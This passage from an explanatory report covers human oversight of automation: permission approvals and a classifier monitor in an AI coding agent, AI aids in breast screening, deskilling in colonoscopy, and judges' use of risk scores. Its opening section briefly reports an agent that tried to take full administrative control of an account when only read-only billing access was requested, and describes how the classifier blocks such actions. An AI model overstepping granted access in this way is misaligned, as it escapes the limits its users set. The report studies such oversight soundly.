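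Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission requests. A perfectly attentive user might approve even more, so that figure doesn't show carelessness. Users' settings are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking.

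Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This fall is close to the measure of fatigue that Ray and colleagues recommend, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests, or cared less because the code was not their own.

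In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans so that a second program, a classifier, checks each of the agent's actions. It blocks those that look destructive or irreversible or that reach outside the user's own systems, and the agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval each time. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier stopped the agent from taking full administrative control of the account.

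The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having them also review everything would have raised the total to just 89.6%. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so it also matters how often this one interrupts ordinary work. At Gusto, a company that uses the new mode, about 10% of sessions included a block.

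Users behave differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. This is perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command and offers a real choice about how to do the work. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't prove that people would notice a dangerous plan. But it suggests that agents should ask for approval at the few points where the user has something to decide. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

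## AI readers in breast cancer screening

Screening mammography, the routine X-raying of healthy women's breasts, is another search for something rare. Radiologists find cancer in roughly five of every 1,000 women screened. Over nearly thirty years, software has marked suspicious spots, suggested ratings and determined how many radiologists look at each image, with very different results.

### Marks on the image

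The earliest widely used programs, known as computer-aided detection, marked possible cancers on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether to follow up each one. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how the software spread in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for using the software. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

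Staffing was another reason to use the software. In European programmes two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but few American practices could afford a second reader. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes Gromet, a supporter of the software, who thought it offered patients a benefit comparable to that of double reading.

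Early tests looked promising only if one ignored the false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers were found only after a negative screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without the software's marks and 42% with them, but they also recalled more healthy women for further tests, in 24% of readings instead of 17%. Their *d′*, the measure of discrimination used earlier for advice, was about 0.50 without the marks and 0.51 with them. The software had made them readier to recall women but hardly any better at telling which women had cancer. This is not surprising, since it had marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases.

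A large 2007 study of ordinary practice, led by Joshua Fenton, found that after seven American facilities adopted the software, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. AuntMinnie reports that critics objected that radiologists had used the software on only 7% of the study's mammograms. That 7% included just 156 women with cancer, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 follow-up that again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

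Lehman and colleagues had far more data, from 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it does not explain the result. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software caught 83% of cancers with it and 90% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that comparison because it covers only a subgroup.

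By one calculation, even if the software raised detection by 20%, as its supporters hoped, it would produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. A radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all the marks and still act on the right one, which is an extreme form of the problem with hospital alerts.

### Cancers without a mark

Readers can also be more likely to miss a cancer when the software fails to mark it. In Britain, Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 professional film readers to judge 60 sets of mammograms, half showing cancer, with the software's output. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software failed on half the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software and found more of the cancers. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

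In 2013 the same group reanalysed a larger British study in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases with and without marks. With the marks, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the most difficult ones. Six readers is a very small sample, and the researchers drew the line between the groups after seeing the data. But the result shows how an average over all readers can hide harm to the best ones on the difficult cases, where a clinic most needs them.

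Modern AI can have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked less often and for a shorter time when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This supports Skitka's view that people often go wrong because they don't look at the evidence, although the test contained many more AI errors than a clinic would see.

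### Wrong ratings

A program can also recommend a conclusion about the whole case. Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from normal to very likely cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

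| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were correct 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as someone who accepted every one. The other two groups lost more accuracy by changing correct suggestions than they gained by correcting wrong ones. Experience mattered most when the suggestion overstated the risk of cancer, because inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions much more often than the others.

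These are some of the largest effects in research on commission errors, but they probably overstate the danger in a clinic. Sánchez points out that a real system would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms with no suggestion. Some of the gap could therefore reflect difficult cases. This deference also isn't unique to machines. In another experiment Sánchez describes, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

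The Radiological Society of North America reports that Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these, and the flight-simulator studies gave mixed results on accountability.

### Following advice or drifting towards it

A person shown a wrong recommendation can follow it outright or shift partway towards it. Shifting partway is called anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a figure one has been shown. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both in pathology, where specialists examine tissue under a microscope. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program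 that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a common method of DNA sequencing needs. Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, where an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The risk when the AI errs is higher, because the 560 also include images on which the AI was right. In another 29 judgements, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

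To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a formula to all the estimates. Leaving out its constant term, it was

final estimate = 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The experts thus gave the AI almost as much weight as themselves. This may have been reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, and the experts' average error without time pressure did fall from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But averaging can also move a correct estimate across a cut-off. If an expert correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI puts it at 35%, the formula gives about 26%, and the laboratory may run a test on a sample that has too few tumour cells. The researchers would count this as automation bias, although the expert had only compromised between the two estimates. The two measures therefore overlap, despite their different names.

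No group made both sets of estimates without AI, which weakens both measures. Some experts would have moved across the 25% line anyway. Second estimates would also tend to resemble the AI's somewhat even if no expert had seen the AI's estimates, because both follow the true figure.

The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. Their estimates moved to the wrong side of the cut-off just as often as without the limit, 19 times in 280, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. They also gave the AI more weight under the time limit. More experienced experts relied on it less. A laboratory could record the expert's estimate before showing the AI's, and ask a second expert whenever the two fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, although Rosbach and colleagues did not test this.

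### One reader or two

In all these designs, the software gave a person something extra to consider. European screening programmes could instead use it to reduce radiologists' workload. Two radiologists read every mammogram in these programmes, although almost all are normal, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes programmes that don't have enough radiologists to do this. If software could pick out the images that most need a second reader, a single radiologist could read each of the others.

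The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested this in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers assigned 105,934 women at random to standard double reading without AI or to a new procedure. In the new procedure, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which decided who would read it:

- For scores of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the examination.
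- For a score of 10, two radiologists read it, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
- For scores above about 9.8, meant to be the riskiest 1%, the program also added a flag. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The software never cleared a woman by itself. In both groups, a radiologist who was unsure could refer a case to a meeting of two radiologists.

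The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, both in the list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious places, but it hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of their reading. They therefore knew the score while they searched the image themselves, but had not yet seen the marks.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (2023), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias" that the score would cause. Radiologists should hesitate to recall a woman over a faint shadow if they know that cancer is very unlikely, and look harder if they know that it is fairly likely. The results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how informative the score was.

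| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, not flagged | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, flagged as extra high | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

The radiologists did not simply obey the flag. They recalled only 189 of the 490 flagged women, of whom 136 had cancer.

### What MASAI found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

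| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In one trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), and it succeeded. It is less certain that AI reduces interval cancers, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

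The interval rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of this gap of about 65. The rest would include cancers that doctors would have found at a later screening, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

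The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found three in situ cancers (those that have not spread into the surrounding tissue) of the least aggressive kind in each group. If AI mostly added harmless findings, one would expect more of these in the AI group. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, so overdiagnosis remains possible.

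MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis, deaths from breast cancer or the time readings took. From the number of readings for the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that using AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour in both groups. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre with one AI program, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The results of Dratsch and colleagues give clinics with junior readers reason to be careful about assuming they would do as well.

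The main risk of using a single reader is that a cancer with a low score is read only once, by someone who expects to find nothing. In earlier studies, the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening. If that held in Sweden, about 20 to 26 of the 203 cancers found in the first 40,000 women screened without AI would have had lower scores. Single readers in the AI group found 36 cancers with lower scores. The comparison is rough, partly because the program gave fewer women a score of 10 than intended, but it does not suggest that removing the second reader caused many cancers to be missed.

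Radiologists' habits might change over time. The increase in detection was 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues think the difference may reflect practice and growing trust. The radiologists saw the program's successes quickly because they soon learned whether the women they had recalled had cancer. But a cancer that both they and the program had missed might take two years to appear.

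### Better software or a better division of work?

MASAI could hardly have used the old software to sort women by risk, because that software marked 82% of healthy cases and so couldn't show which women needed only one reader. Transpara gave its highest score to 7% of the women, and that group had 85% of the cancers the radiologists found. Better software therefore made the new division of work possible, but this doesn't show whether the extra cancers were detected because of the software or the division of work.

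The old and new results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The American studies added software to a single reader, and it appeared not to help. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, used the older software to replace a second reader. One reader with software caught 87.2% of cancers and two readers caught 87.7%, though the single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. One reader with the older software thus roughly matched two readers, while the MASAI procedure found more cancers than two readers did. This suggests that the newer software is better, but MASAI readers were also told the risk in advance, and the riskiest cases still had a second reader.

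Other studies of modern AI suggest that the procedure matters too. Hernström and colleagues cite one from Sweden and one from Hungary in which a single reader plus AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in the Swedish study did not see the AI's results while reading. Instead, the program sent high-scoring cases to a meeting. MASAI may have found a larger increase because its radiologists could see the scores and marks, or because the studies used different programs.

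A Spanish study of about 12,000 women kept both readers and gave them Transpara's output. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, but the readers' workload did not fall. If that result is reliable, seeing the output accounts for much of the extra detection, and sorting the cases accounts for the saved work. However, the study compared these women with women screened earlier, so something besides AI may have changed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* lists two more non-randomised studies, in which detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI.

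Newer software alone may not add much more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. Several other programs have reached a similar overall accuracy, which may mean the technology is close to its limit on this task.

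To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. A trial could assign women to four groups, varying whether the score decides the number of readers and whether the readers see the program's output. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to compare two groups, so a trial with four might need 200,000. Another comparison could keep the procedure the same and use an older program in place of a newer one. Researchers could do part of this without new patients by using the MASAI mammograms, which Lång and colleagues planned to store for testing later software. Running several programs on them would show how each would have sorted the women. It would not show how radiologists would have responded to each program's marks, the step at which the old software failed.

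## Skill loss in AI-assisted colonoscopy

The mammography studies tested radiologists while they could see an AI program's output. Hospitals also need to know how well doctors work without a program after months of using one, since software breaks down and doctors move to clinics that don't have it. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, a search for growths in the large bowel.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. Some of the growths, or polyps, are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so removing them helps prevent it. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer. But the rate is a coarse measure, because finding one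 tiny adenoma counts as much as finding five large ones, and the rate also depends on which patients the doctor examines.

The software analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor decides whether the box contains a polyp, and still has to find any polyps the software misses.

### Does the software help?

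Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% of those without it. Results from ordinary practice have been less consistent. At Zhou's hospital the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep the system.

The largest test in ordinary practice took place in US veterans' hospitals. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) report in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that 42 randomly selected facilities received AI devices and 97 did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in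 VA network, study finds*, detection improved about equally for doctors with low and high initial rates, and the veterans' health service has since bought devices for all its facilities. Doctors did not find significantly more cancers with AI, and nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas will mean fewer cancers later.

### The fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied unaided detection at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI in late 2021. The software then turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared procedures without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with procedures on AI-free dates in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI was introduced,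 to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. Before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without AI, or 22.4%. This is a fall of six points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Detection fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

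Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* is stronger than the evidence supports. The study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger. The researchers did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of all patients, so they could not fully adjust for it.

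Zhou adds that the researchers explain little about how they selected patients. Each centre supplied between 197 and 201 procedures for the earlier period, which looks more like a quota than a count of every eligible patient. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the tube. Doctors who withdraw it quickly see less of the lining, and all of them might have hurried if their clinics had become busier.

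The results on the dates with AI make it more plausible that the mix of patients had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures on those dates, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. If AI helps and the patients were similar, we would expect the rate to rise. Patients with fewer adenomas would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. However, the difference could also be due to chance.

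Budzyń and colleagues offer another reading, in which the doctors had become worse and AI made up for only part of the loss. They suggest that the same thing may have happened in earlier trials, making AI look good because it was compared with doctors who had already come to depend on it. The veterans' study is evidence against this as a general explanation for AI's benefit, because its control facilities had no AI devices and the facilities with AI improved on their own earlier rates.

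Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the other measures in the Polish study, which did not fall significantly. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but it varies so much between patients that the study could not rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half. Doctors might also keep finding large growths while missing more small ones, in which case the harm to patients would be smaller than the fall in the detection rate suggests.

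The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, so the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the lost detections. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance, which could explain why those centres saw larger falls than the others, but not why rates fell at all four.

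van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, argue that it gives no reason to retreat from AI. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for controlled trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

### No lasting change in Norway

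Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Norway's national register uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the polyp, although the doctor has to estimate the size by eye.

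| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their overall rate was also higher after AI than before it, mostly because three doctors with low rates did few procedures in the last phase. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of procedures before AI and 38.8% after it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, neither group showed a significant lasting gain or loss.

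The experienced doctors are more like those in Poland, but AI did not measurably help them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and used it little. Doctors who pay little attention to the boxes have no reason to become dependent on them, so this group may have been a weak test of skill loss.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Its 53 doctors worked both with and without AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection rates as 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

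The researchers tracked changes in skill by keeping a running total of each group's successes and failures against a target, in blocks of 50 unaided procedures. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before AI arrived got better at working without it, while those who had started below 25% did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, finds this reassuring but notes that the result comes from a single hospital and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the hospital had no comparison group that never used it.

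Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more of the most serious growths in the rooms without AI, which could mean that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it.

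The adenoma counts are nearly equal. The percentages (4.6% and 3.0%) differ more, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and AI had added many small ones to the total. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the numbers are small. The cancers also averaged 2 cm across, and a few extra boxes seem unlikely to make a doctor overlook something that size. The researchers think the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching did not capture, which seems more likely.

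### How small a loss could they detect?

A study that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. If *p* is the detection rate at the start, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of procedures in the two periods, then the smallest loss that a study would detect four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% standard of statistical significance with the 80% chance of meeting it. The table shows the formula's result for each study. The Japanese researchers did not compare two periods, so the last row is calculated as if they had split their unaided procedures into an earlier and a later half.

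| Study | Unaided procedures compared | Smallest loss likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 795 and 648 | 6.7 points |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 1,075 and 1,045 | 5.5 points |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 678 and 476 | 7.8 points |
| Japan, if split in half | 1,178 and 1,178 | 5.4 points |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the formula treats each procedure as independent, but a few doctors did them all. Even on these figures, none of the studies could reliably detect a loss of three or four points. A loss of that size would matter, because the gain from AI in the veterans' hospitals was only about five points.

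The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a lasting fall of about five points to a rise of about two. They make a lasting loss as large as the six points in the Polish study unlikely, but a smaller one is still plausible. The Polish study included so few procedures that only a fall of about 4.5 points or more would have been statistically significant. If the true loss was three points, the study could have produced a significant result only by overestimating it, which is a reason to suspect that six points is too high.

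Researchers would need about 3,500 unaided procedures in each group to detect a three-percentage-point loss from a starting rate of 28%, and more after allowing for differences between doctors. The veterans' hospitals do around 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so they could run such a study. Dominitz and colleagues left the question of skill loss open because they had no record of which procedures used AI and so could not pick out the unaided ones.

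### The skilling effect

More procedures would not fix the comparison itself. The Polish and Norwegian studies both measured doctors against their own earlier performance, but doctors can change over time without AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what researchers should be trying to measure, which they call the skilling effect:

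skilling effect = unaided performance after repeated assistance − unaided performance at the same time without any earlier assistance

A negative result means deskilling, and a positive one means that people kept something they learned from the machine. The second term describes something that did not happen to the people who had assistance, so researchers have to estimate it from other people.

Suppose an inexperienced doctor finds polyps in 30% of procedures. After a year of practice without AI the rate would have been 36%, but after a year with AI it is 33% when the software is off. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of three points, while the skilling effect is a loss of three. This could have happened in Norway, where the inexperienced doctors did their last procedures about 17 months after their first ones on average. Their steady unaided rate might conceal improvement that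 they would have made without AI. (Failing to acquire a skill makes the skilling effect negative, just as losing one does.)

Assigning AI at random to individual procedures doesn't solve the problem, because the same doctors then work both with and without it, and using it may already have changed their unaided work. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the doctors instead, in a design they call a stepped double wedge trial. Some doctors always have AI assistance, some never have it, some start without it and gain it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times.

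At any point in the trial, researchers can compare doctors who have just lost AI with doctors who have not yet had it. Both groups work unaided in the same month, so a suspended screening programme or a change in the waiting list should affect them equally. The trial would also keep following the doctors who had lost AI to see whether their performance recovered. The drawback is that the trial needs many doctors, because only a few lose AI at any one time. Researchers seldom plan for the effects of repeated exposure at all. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with them.

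### Lost ability or less effort?

Even a well-measured fall in detection would not show that doctors had lost an ability, because a doctor who can still recognise every kind of polyp will find fewer by looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which describes a loss of effort more than a loss of ability.

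If the Polish fall was real, reduced effort is a more likely explanation than lost skill. The doctors had decades of experience, and after AI arrived they still did 47% of the study's procedures without it, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what a polyp looks like within three months. Airline pilots in the 747 simulator mostly kept their manual control skills after years of flying on autopilot. The Norwegian result also fits this explanation, because doctors whose AI has gone for good can no longer treat an unaided day as an exception. Pedersen and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect may fade once AI is gone. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the Polish and Norwegian studies differed in many other ways, including the software and the measure of detection.

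A third possibility is that doctors learn to search differently. Zhou describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when AI was marking it. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI to draw a box might search the same way without AI, even if they try just as hard. The experiment measured eye movements only while people were watching the video, so it doesn't show that the habit carries over to unaided procedures.

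Researchers could separate these explanations by testing doctors as well as counting what they find in ordinary work. The doctors would look for polyps in recorded videos before they started using AI and again some months later, knowing they would be scored. If their test scores stayed the same while their everyday detection fell, they would still have the ability but be using it less. Withdrawal times and eye movements on days without AI would help show whether they were hurrying or searching differently.

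The best remedy depends on whether doctors are losing ability or making less effort. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate monitoring of detection with and without it. Practice makes sense if doctors are losing ability, but the Polish doctors already had frequent days without AI, so if their detection did fall, that much practice did not prevent it. If the cause is reduced effort, telling doctors their unaided detection rates might help more.

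The software could also make unaided performance easier to measure. On days without AI, it could run silently and record what it would have marked, and the hospital could then count how many of those polyps the doctor found. This count would depend much less than the detection rate does on how many adenomas the patients have. The colonoscopy studies did not do this. The software would sometimes spot a polyp that the doctor had passed, which would be a problem if it stayed silent. It could instead record the miss and then show the mark before the procedure ends, so that the doctor could go back and look.

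## Risk scores used by judges and child-welfare staff

In many US courts, judges see a risk score when they decide whether a newly arrested person should wait for trial at home or in jail. The score estimates the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. Some judges also see a score at sentencing. Because these scores predict future behavior, a judge who doubts one can't check it the way a doctor can look at the bowel again when they doubt a box on a colonoscopy screen.

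Judges often reject recommendations based on these scores. It is hard to tell whether that is under-reliance or good judgement, partly because no one can observe how a jailed person would have behaved if released.

### What judges did with the scores

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used arrest records from New York City to estimate what courts could gain by following a machine learning model. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, letting the model choose whom to detain would cut missed court dates by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1% with the same number of people in jail. Courts could instead detain 42% fewer people with no rise in missed court dates.

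These estimates assume that judges follow the model, but they usually make the final decision themselves. In June 2011 a Kentucky law recommended that judges not require defendants with a low or moderate risk score to post money bail, a sum paid to leave jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had complied, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

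In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people who scored just low enough to receive the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who narrowly missed it. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The overall incarceration rate did not change, reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges appeared to use the scores less as time went on.

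Age accounts for part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, adds that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall.

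A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may accept the prediction but disagree about how to act on it. Calculations of whether human checking reduces errors can't show whether such an override is a mistake, because they apply only when the person and the machine have the same aim. A court has to decide what the sentence is meant to achieve before it counts overrides as errors.

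### A recommendation as cover

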